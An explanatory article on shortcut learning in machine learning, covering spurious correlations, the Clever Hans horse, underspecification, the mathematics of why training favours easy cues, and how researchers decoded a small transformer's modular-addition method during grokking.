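# Machine Learning Systems That Change Their Own Method, and Why Designers May Not Know Which Method a Model Uses

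## Intended methods, learned methods and shortcuts

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Engineers collect inputs with known answers, such as chest X-rays that doctors have marked as sick or healthy, and a training program adjusts a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs mostly match those answers. The engineers usually have in mind a way of reaching the answer, which is the intended method. For chest X-rays, they would like the model to use the lesion, as a radiologist does. The learned method is the computation the trained model actually carries out. Sometimes it relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in the examples, such as the kind of scanner that took the picture. Researchers call such a method a shortcut. It can score as well as the intended method as long as the kind of scanner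 predicts illness, but it fails on images where that is no longer true.

### How a model gets its method

A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters. There may be two of them or, in the large version of Google's language model BERT, 340 million. At the start of training they are typically random and the outputs are useless. The training program then repeats a short cycle. It runs some examples through the model, compares the outputs with the known answers, and computes a single number, the loss, which is larger the further off the outputs are. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, and with θ standing for all the parameters together, the quantity to bring down is the average

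L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where f is the model and ℓ is the penalty on one example. For yes-or-no questions the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer: close to zero for a confident right answer, very large for a confident wrong one. Calculus supplies the gradient of L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the program moves the parameters a small step the opposite way:

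θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

with η setting the size of the step. This is gradient descent. After enough repetitions the loss is small and training stops.

The training objective contains only inputs, answers and parameters, with no term for how the model gets from an input to an answer. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) trace much of the problem to this omission. Because the objective doesn't account for misleading cues, a model may come to rely on one that closely tracks the answer. Another survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), gives the example of a model that has to separate waterbirds from landbirds. The model gets pictures and labels, but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. If most of the waterbirds have water behind them, the model can make the loss small by using the background.

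Before training a model, engineers set aside a random part of the data, called the held-out test set, and later report the model's score on it. This is a good defence against memorisation, because a model that has merely stored the training answers does badly on pictures that were not in the training data. It offers almost no protection against shortcuts, because a random split leaves the same sort of water behind the same sort of bird in both the training data and the test set, so a model that relies on the water can still score well.

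### The portable scanner

Suppose that a training set holds 100 chest X-rays, of which 50 show disease, and that two kinds of scanner took them.

| | Portable scanner | Fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 45 | 5 |
| Healthy | 5 | 45 |

One possible method, the scanner rule, labels every portable image "sick" and every other image "healthy". It gets 45 sick patients and 45 healthy ones right, so it scores 90%. Another, the lesion rule, looks for lesions in the lung. It also scores 90%, making 10 errors because some lesions are faint and some harmless shadows look like lesions. Both rules would score about 90% again on a held-out set from the same source, so nobody could tell from the scores which rule the model had learned.

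Another hospital uses the portable scanner for everyone, and half of its patients are sick, as before. There, the scanner rule labels everyone sick and is right half the time. The lesion rule is still right 90% of the time, provided that lesions show up as clearly on portable images.

In standard terminology, the lesion is the core feature, the part of the input that the intended method uses. The link between the portable scanner and disease is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. The scanner rule is a shortcut, a learned method that relies on such a correlation and scores well as long as the correlation holds. The move to the new hospital causes a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

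A confounder is a third factor tied to both the input and the answer. One could easily have produced the pattern in the table. For example, half of the images might come from a hospital with portable machines and mostly very ill patients, and the other half from a clinic with a fixed machine and mostly healthy ones. The site would then predict both the scanner and the diagnosis, even though the scanner doesn't cause illness. Real chest X-ray models have used hospital-specific metal tokens in this way, as Jiang and colleagues note. Many machine learning papers use "confounder" loosely for the misleading cue itself, which here is the scanner. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping the word for the common cause, which is sensible because the cue and its cause need different remedies.

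The same survey separates spurious correlations by their source. Some exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The scanner cue could be either kind. Perhaps staff everywhere wheel portable machines to the beds of patients too ill to walk, or perhaps somebody pooled data from two dissimilar hospitals. More careful collection would fix the pooling but wouldn't change how staff scan patients who can't walk.

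A model with enough parameters can also use both cues at once, a case the two-rule version leaves out. Suppose the example has 1,000 images, and the lesion rule's mistakes are split evenly between sick and healthy patients and are independent of the scanner type. A lesion and the portable scanner then occur together on 410 images, and 405 of those patients are sick. On another 410 images both cues indicate a healthy patient, and 405 of those patients are healthy. The cues conflict on the remaining 180, where half of the patients are sick. A model that combines the cues and guesses at random when they conflict gets 810 plus 90 right, which is again 90%. At the portable-only hospital, the cues conflict on every image without a lesion, so the combined model's accuracy drops to 70%.

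So three learned methods can all score 90% on the test and then score 50%, 70% and 90% after the same move. The loss does differ between them, but not in a helpful way. It averages about 0.33 per image for a model that uses the lesion alone, with well-judged probabilities, and about 0.18 for one that combines the cues. With these numbers, gradient descent can lower the loss by making the model use the scanner too, even when it already reads lesions as well as it can.

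### From a horse to neural networks

The best-known case of an unintended method involved a horse named Hans. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited Hans, who tapped out the answers to sums, spelled words and gave the day of the week for a date. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no tricks, but it hadn't settled whether the horse could think. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the tests that settled the question that autumn and published them in 1907.

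Pfungst asked Hans the same kind of question under two conditions. As he reported in *Clever Hans*, the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present knew it. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number to the horse so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answers. In tests with large blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

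The cue was tiny. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, without his meaning it to, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. This makes the case unusually strong because it shows that the cue could produce a wrong answer Pfungst had chosen. A sceptic could have attributed failures alone to an upset horse.

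Hans the horse earned bread and carrots for tapping out correct answers, and he could do this by watching the questioner. The reward didn't require him to do arithmetic, just as a training loss doesn't require a model to use lesions. More correct answers in front of an audience would never have revealed his method, so someone had to separate the questioner's cues from the correct answer.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains various failures of modern systems as shortcut learning. In a toy example, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can separate these pictures: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are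 smaller), or by location. All three also work on held-out test pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between location and category, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned to classify by location.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that nothing in the training images marks shape as the intended solution, though people think the task is obviously about shape and find the model's solution perverse. They add that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it treats all positions in an image alike. The learned method therefore depends on the model's architecture as well as the data, the loss and the optimiser. Researchers study the problem under different names, including "simplicity bias" and "distributionally robust optimization", and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut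 Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) is a recent attempt to compare the remedies.

### Equal scores, different models

If several methods fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined how much this choice matters. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with nearly the same held-out score.

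The simplest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average length of infection D. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 per day with D = 5 days and β = 0.4 per day with D = 10 days both give growth of 0.3 per day and fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 23% of the population is infected with the first pair of values and about 40% with the second. In their simulations, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D at which the fitting started.

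Large networks behave the same way. The team trained 50 copies of a common image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the initial parameters and other chance elements of training. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated pictures. Even on the standard test, two copies gave different answers 16% of the time. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease also diverged on images from a type of camera absent from their training data, although that comparison used only 287 images.

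Pixelated pictures show that the copies differ, but not which cues they use. An experiment with BERT comes closer to identifying the cues. D'Amour and colleagues trained the model five times from scratch and adapted each version twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models agreed well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this across professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each job was only 0.3 in some models but reached 0.7 in others. The data and procedure were identical, so the differences in how much the models relied on gender were due to chance alone.

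D'Amour's group also separates underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the misleading cue adds real information during training, so a model must use it to get the best score. The scanner is such a cue because the lesion rule makes errors. In the stars and moons example, the misleading cue adds no information because shape alone already settles every case.

Definitions in the literature do not always cover both. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, call part of an input spurious if it carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such information in deployment. Read strictly, this definition excludes the location of the stars, although a network relied on it. It does fit their own experiment, in which they trained a model to predict which of two search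 algorithms would do better on a numerical problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the solutions' values without changing their order cannot change which algorithm does better. Stretching did change the model's predictions, and its R², the share of variation it accounts for, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that stretching does not affect scored 0.45 both before and after. Few tests of a shortcut are this clean, because here the right answers provably did not change.

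### When the method can change

A model's parameters fix its learned method, so the method changes only when they do. That can happen at three different times.

A model's method can change within a single training run. Jiang and colleagues describe a common pattern in which models learn the spurious cue early, because it is simple or strongly tied to the answer, and learn the core feature later, though traces of the cue remain. Stopping a run early may therefore produce a model that uses a different method from one trained for longer.

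A model's method can also change without affecting its test score when engineers retrain or update it. The 50 image classifiers show that a new seed is enough, and new data can change the method far more. Suppose the hospital in the scanner example buys portable machines for every ward and retrains its model on the new images. Every image now comes from the same type of scanner, so the model can no longer use the scanner to make its predictions and has to rely on the lesion. The test score stays at 90%, even though the method has changed completely, in this case for the better.

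Finally, the parameters can keep changing after release. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, distinguishes "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm's parameters are fixed at release, so it treats the same input the same way until the maker issues a new version. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from the data it receives in use, so its output for a given input may differ from what it was when regulators cleared it. The FDA acknowledges that it did not design its traditional device rules for adaptive algorithms.

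Locking a system keeps its method the same but doesn't guarantee its accuracy. The scanner rule's accuracy fell from 90% to 50% because the hospital was different, although none of the system's parameters had changed. An adaptive system can fail in the same way, and its method can also change after an inspection, so findings about which cues it used in March may no longer apply in June.

A system "changes its own procedure" through arithmetic. An update rule written by engineers uses data to compute new parameter values, which change how the model reaches its answers. The rule works the same way whether the model comes to rely on the lesion or on the scanner. The model does not need to intend the change or be aware that another method ever existed.

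## Why training favours the easier cue: mathematical results

A reader can follow the arithmetic of training by hand if the model is small enough. A model with only two inputs can learn a shortcut, and the same example shows when further training does and does not move the model away from that shortcut.

### One step from zero

Give every example a label y of +1 or −1. The core feature, c, equals 0.2y, so it is small but always agrees with the label. The shortcut, s, is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in 90% of examples. In the chest X-ray setting, c would be a faint lesion that never misleads, and s an obvious scanner type that sometimes does. The model is a logistic regression with one weight per input. Its output is

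f = uc + vs,

and it turns f into a probability σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) that the label is +1. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−yf)). The quantity yf is the example's margin, which is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence.

Differentiating the loss shows that each example pushes u by σ(−yf)·yc and v by σ(−yf)·ys. The factor σ(−yf) is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong answer, so an example that already comes out confidently right hardly pushes at all. With both weights at zero, this factor is ½ for every example. The average pushes are then

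- on the core weight u: ½ × 0.2 = 0.1
- on the shortcut weight v: ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4.

After one step of size η, the core feature's weight is 0.1η and the shortcut's is 0.4η. The core feature contributes 0.2 × 0.1η = 0.02η to the size of the output and the shortcut contributes 0.4η, which is 20 times as much. The core feature's small size both limits how far its weight moves and shrinks what that weight adds to the output. The model now gets every agreeing example right and every conflicting one wrong, for an accuracy of 90%.

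Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a general version for very wide networks. If a share α of the examples agrees with the shortcut, the shortcut grows faster at first exactly when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the two features. In the example these are the squared sizes, 1 and 0.04, so the shortcut leads whenever it agrees with the label more than 52% of the time. They also prove that the early loss falls on agreeing examples and rises on conflicting ones. With η = 1, the first step above takes the loss from 0.69 to 0.51 on the agreeing examples and to 0.90 on the others.

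### What the conflicting cases do later

As training continues, the model gets the agreeing examples right with growing confidence, so they change u and v less. The conflicting examples, which it gets confidently wrong, change them more, lowering v and, like every example, raising u. The table tracks the model with η = 1.

| Steps | Core contributes | Shortcut contributes | Margin on conflicting examples |
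|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.38 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.65 | −1.53 |
| 33 | 0.29 | 1.98 | −1.69 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 1.75 | −1.04 |
| 250 | 1.43 | 1.43 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.97 | 1.17 | 1.80 |

The shortcut's contribution peaks after about 33 steps, and the core feature overtakes it after about 250. Accuracy stays at 90% all that time and then jumps to 100%. The training and test scores jump together, unlike in delayed generalisation, where the test score jumps long after the training score. Somebody who stopped training at step 100 because accuracy hadn't moved since step 1 would have a model that relies on the shortcut. If 1% of examples conflict with the shortcut instead of 10%, the core feature takes roughly 4,000 steps to overtake it.

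*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) recounts earlier work proving that when a linear model can separate the two classes, gradient training converges to the maximum-margin solution. Among all weight vectors of the same length, this is the one whose worst example has the largest margin. Here the worst margin is 0.2u − |v|, which for a fixed length is largest when v = 0, so the maximum-margin solution uses the core feature alone. However, only the ratio of the weights converges to this solution. The core weight grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while the shortcut's weight settles near log 3, or 1.10, so the shortcut's share of the output shrinks towards zero.

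If the shortcut agrees with the label 100% of the time, every example pushes the weights in the same direction, and the core feature's weight stays at 0.2 times the shortcut's. The shortcut contributes 25 times as much as the core feature throughout training. The maximum-margin solution has the same ratio of weights, so more training only makes the model more confident. After release, the model will misclassify cases where the shortcut conflicts with the core feature.

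In the two-input model, even a single conflicting example would eventually be enough to remove the shortcut, since only the core feature can classify it correctly. Real models have thousands of inputs and can memorise a conflicting example by its peculiarities, such as a smudge in one corner. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* names this memorisation as one reason very large models are prone to shortcuts. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) gives a condition for it by comparing two weight vectors that ignore the shortcut. The first is the shortest that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The second is the shortest that gives the conflicting examples that margin and puts the rest on the right side by any margin. If the second is much shorter than the first, the maximum-margin solution must keep a large shortcut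 component, because the shortcut can give the majority their margin with little added length and a little memorisation handles the exceptions. In the two-input model both vectors have u = 5, so the second is no shorter and the shortcut drops out.

### The neural tangent kernel

For a network with many layers, nobody can follow each weight this way. Theorists often track the outputs instead, using the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is

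K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the parameters. It measures how far a small training step on x′ moves the output on x. In the two-input model it is 0.04yy′ + ss′. For two examples with the same label but opposite shortcut values, this comes to 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. A step that improves the answer on one of them therefore worsens it on the other.

Computing K for every pair of training examples gives a square table. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training set that change independently, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue λ. If the loss is squared error and the kernel stays fixed, as it does in the limit of an infinitely wide network, the error remaining along a pattern after time t is e^(−ηλt) times its initial value. In the two-input model the eigenvalues, averaged over the examples, are about 1.03 and 0.014. The pattern with the larger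 eigenvalue is almost exactly the shortcut. The other pattern is nearly ten times as large on conflicting examples as on agreeing ones, so it amounts to the correction that the conflicting examples need. The model learns this correction about 73 times more slowly than the shortcut.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, prove that this is typical of linear networks when the data form Gaussian clusters, which are round clouds of points. An eigenfunction is the continuous counterpart of an eigenvector. Other things being equal, a cluster with a larger share of the data produces a larger eigenvalue. If most waterbirds appear on water, the direction of the "waterbird on water" cluster has a large eigenvalue and the network learns it early.

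Their other main result concerns the fully trained network. With squared error, and clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another, the weight on the direction of cluster k has size

π_k m_k / (V + π_k m_k²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k the distance of its centre from the origin, and V the average spread of the clusters. If the spread is zero, π_k cancels and rare clusters count as much as common ones. Take m = 1 and V = 0.1, though, and a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.9, while one with 10% gets 0.5. No amount of training removes this difference, since these weights already minimise the loss. Some earlier work had blamed shortcuts mainly on the pull towards maximum margin. Lim and colleagues show that a penalty on large outputs, which counteracts that pull, leads in the limit to the squared-error solution, and this still favours the common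 cluster.

They then tested a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on photographs of birds and of celebrities' faces. The labels that matched the shortcut aligned better with the top eigenvectors of the network's kernel than the true labels did. This supports the theory by linking the kernel to the learned method. However, the team found the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so the comparison wouldn't have identified the shortcut in advance.

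### Availability and predictivity

In the two-input model, the shortcut was less reliable than the core feature but five times as large. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature's predictivity is the probability that it indicates the correct label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They varied availability by amplifying the feature or by passing it through a random network that the model had to undo.

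The researchers built datasets in which the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut's was equal or lower. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would sometimes use the shortcut, so they measured how far a trained network's reliance on it exceeded the ideal. When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, although it was less predictive. This effect was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little excess reliance, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, was enough to produce it.

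According to the accompanying theorems, availability bias is absent in linear networks and present in ReLU networks. This is compatible with the two-input model, which is linear and plainly favours the larger feature at first, because the theorems concern the function that a very wide network ends up with, not the path to it. Their measure is how the pattern of the network's predictions changes when a feature is rescaled. In a linear network, under the theorems' assumptions, rescaling changes only the overall strength of the output, so the measure is zero for both features whatever their sizes. For ReLU networks, the first difference appears in the ninth derivative, after two approximations that treat the clusters as nearly point-like and replace the true kernel with a quadratic. When two features are equally predictive, the bias favours the more available one. This result is better evidence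 for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The experiments with images are easier to interpret. In one, the colours of a circle and a square each predicted the label, and a ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it covered more pixels, even if its colour was the less reliable predictor. In another, the same kind of network, trained on composite pictures of birds, was more sensitive to the background than an ideal classifier would have been. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown against the "wrong" background. Backgrounds are therefore available partly because they fill most of the picture.

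### Simplicity bias

How easy a cue is to learn depends on how its values relate to the classes, as well as on its size. Suppose an input is always 0 in one class, while in the other it is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. The input determines the class perfectly, but no single threshold separates the classes, and its average is 0 in both. Training would therefore not push a linear model that starts from zero towards using it.

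Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature that needs one threshold is simpler than one that needs four. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find models that use the simple features.

The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A simple input separates the classes with a single threshold, a more complex one needs two, and the rest are noise. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the weights on the simple input are roughly √d times as large as those on the complex one, where d is the number of inputs. The complex input's weights have barely moved from their random starting values. A maximum-margin network would use both inputs about equally. The proof assumes that only the first layer learns, that d is large and that the number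 of training examples is within a certain range.

In experiments, networks relied almost entirely on the easier cue. In one dataset, each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Swapping the vehicles at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits ruined their accuracy. Yet one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicles were the only cue. In synthetic data, networks used one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones.

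In another experiment in the paper, the simple feature could support at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could support 100%. Fully connected networks trained on both kinds of feature used only the simple one and scored about 95% on test data, even after a search over training settings. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%.

### The XOR task

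The simplicity theorem describes a network after a fixed number of steps, and the kernel results assume a kernel that doesn't change. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) drops both restrictions for one task. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither input alone carries any information about the label. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label except in a share λ of cases, and the remaining inputs are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and both layers learn by ordinary gradient steps on small batches of fresh data.

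The proof divides training into phases:

1. Within a very short time, the sign of each unit's weight on the shortcut comes to match the sign of its output weight.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights that compute XOR can grow at a similar rate, but from a much smaller base, and the network soon predicts from the shortcut alone.
3. For the rest of training, the majority examples have large margins and push very little. This slows the growth of the shortcut weights, and it almost stops the growth of the XOR weights, which needed the same push.

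The network learns the shortcut first, and because the shortcut makes most of the examples easy, it also removes most of the pressure to learn anything else. By the end of training, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut and XOR agree and to 0% on examples where they conflict, with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log n as the number of inputs, n, grows. There is no full proof for a constant share of conflicting cases, but the simulation results are more encouraging. When the share was large enough, the shortcut weights grew, overshot and shrank, and some units then learned XOR. The network kept the shortcut, with separate groups of units for the two cues.

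A simplified calculation for a single unit explains the difference. The shortcut stops growing when the margin it produces reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), or about 2.2 for λ = 0.1. In the two-input model, the shortcut's weight would settle at the same value if the core feature were missing. Once the shortcut stops growing, the XOR weights grow exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of cases conflict, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. Rare exceptions still push the network towards XOR, but a training run of ordinary length may end before they have much effect.

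### When more data or longer training helps

Longer training helps in the two-input model because the core feature is perfect and some examples contradict the shortcut. Without such examples, longer training changes nothing. It also doesn't help if the core feature is sometimes wrong, as the lesion rule was in the scanner example. If the core feature, like the shortcut, agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the two features' errors are independent, the loss has a minimum at finite weights, where each feature contributes log 9 to the output. Training stops there, and the model relies on both cues equally. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of this mixture more precise.

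The effect of the amount of data is the subject of Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N examples by first sending a model and then correcting its errors. The cost in bits is

(length of the model) + N × (average cost of encoding each label with it).

When the number of examples, N, is small, the length of the model matters most. When N is large, the number of bits wasted per label matters more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while the intended method takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The intended method has the shorter total description once N passes 2,500. A third method, which also uses subtle traces of where each image came from, takes 5,100 bits and wastes none, so its total is the shortest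 once N passes 40,000. More data therefore helps when it shifts training from the shortcut to the intended method, but does harm when it shifts training to the third method, if the traces are missing or mean something else in later use.

To test this, the team trained networks to classify handwritten digits as below or above 5. In some runs, the digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue, and in others, a small watermark was a reliable cue that took many examples to learn. Networks switched from using colour to using shape as the training set grew, and from shape to the watermark as it grew further. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across the settings tried, though the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts an abrupt change. Marty and colleagues also point out that the theory assumes each candidate method uses a separate set of features, which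 is seldom true of natural data.

A dataset's mix of examples can matter more than its size. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on the composite bird pictures. They kept the training set the same size and varied the share of birds on the "wrong" background.

| Conflicting share in training | Accuracy, landbirds on water | Accuracy, waterbirds on land |
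|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 84% |
| 25% | 95% | 74% |
| 5% | 78% | 46% |
| 0% | 34% | 22% |

The trend matches the theory's prediction. In the bottom row, the network did better than the two-input model, which would get every conflicting case wrong. One likely reason is that the network had already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, so it didn't have to learn what birds look like from scratch. In the compression account, such earlier training shortens the description of the intended method.

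### From small models to large ones

Each of these proofs gets its precision from assumptions that large models don't satisfy. The kernel results require infinite width or a linear network, and the theorems on simplicity and XOR require one hidden layer and a number of inputs that tends to infinity. All of the proofs concern classification with fixed labels, so they don't cover reinforcement learning, where a model's actions affect the data it learns from.

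The conclusions can also depend on details that practitioners treat as minor. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives that training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours core features. Yet in the two-input model, full-dataset training ends on the core feature, and LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a network trained on small batches keeps the shortcut. These results don't contradict one another, because each holds under its own assumptions, but no one can tell from the theorems alone which of them applies to a given large model.

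A more basic problem is deciding which cues count as "simple". Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah's team could count the straight pieces because they had built the inputs themselves. Nobody can do the same for "signs of pneumonia" in an X-ray or "sarcasm" in a sentence, so researchers can't use the theorems to rank the cues in such data before training. Calling a cue simple just because the trained model used it doesn't explain why the model used it.

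Researchers also use simplicity bias to explain why large networks do well on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that these explanations lack a proof linking the simplicity of an individual model to its performance on new data. Classical learning theory proves such a link, but for the simplicity of a whole class of models. A preference for simple models can therefore lead to the intended method or to a shortcut, and somebody has to examine a particular network to learn which one it has acquired.

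## A small network whose change of method was decoded

Modular addition is ordinary addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock p is 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. The task suits close study because researchers can list every possible question and already know several methods of answering it, one of which they may recognise in a network's weights.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tasks of this kind. A network would get every training example right early on while doing no better than chance on examples it had not seen. Long after its training score had stopped improving, its test score rose to 100%. They named this delayed improvement grokking, and found that smaller training sets made the delay longer.

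Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what changes inside such a network during the delay (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained the network on 30% of these, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network was a tiny transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It had a single layer with 512 neurons and four attention heads, which carry information from one position in the input to another. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low for most of the first 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then rose to nearly 100%.

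### Addition by angles

The finished network puts the numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour spans 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The method then has three steps.

1. Turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5.
2. Combine them with the school identities for the sum of two angles, A and B:
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5
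   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87
3. Score every candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between it and the result, and pick the highest.

Step 2 gives the point at 60°, because 270° + 150° = 420°, which is 60° past a full turn. Adding angles on a circle therefore does the wrapping round automatically. In step 3, the answer 2 sits at 60° and scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

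A lead of 0.13 over the neighbours is thin, and with 113 numbers on the circle it would be far thinner. The network widens it by doing the same calculation at several frequencies. At frequency k, the number a gets the angle 2πka/p, and the final score of c is a weighted sum over the chosen frequencies of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

With k = 5 on the clock, each hour is worth 150°. The right answer still scores 1, but its neighbours now score −0.87. Adding the scores for k = 1 and k = 5 gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and 1 for the next-best answers, so the right answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda's team studied most closely used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, almost as high as the right one, but −0.99 at k = 35.

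### Reading the method from the weights

To find this, the researchers used the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. They applied it to the table of values that the network stores for its 113 input numbers. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of those.

They then traced the waves forward through the network. An attention head multiplies the content it carries by an attention weight, which depends on the two input numbers. Here the weight rose and fell as a wave of a single frequency. In two of the four heads, the content was a wave of that same frequency, so the multiplication gave products like the cos A cos B of step 2. Further on, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula in one frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in their activity. The weights that turn neuron activity into scores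 had only ten directions that mattered, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

A formula can fit a network's activity without describing anything the network uses, so deletion tests are stronger evidence. When the team removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. When they kept only those ten directions, the loss halved. The parts missing from their description were, on balance, noise that slightly hurt the network. Four more runs from different random seeds ended with the same kind of method, but each used three or four frequencies, and the frequencies differed.

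### The change before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for its beginnings earlier in the training run. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly while a mechanism forms, even if the network's scores do not change.

The first, restricted loss, is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls once the new method begins to work, however much noise the other frequencies contain. The second, excluded loss, is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers are spread across all frequencies, so losing a few barely harms them. If the excluded loss goes up, the network has come to depend on the new method for examples it had previously memorised.

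| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary losses | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | training falls, test stays high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | both flat | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | test drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

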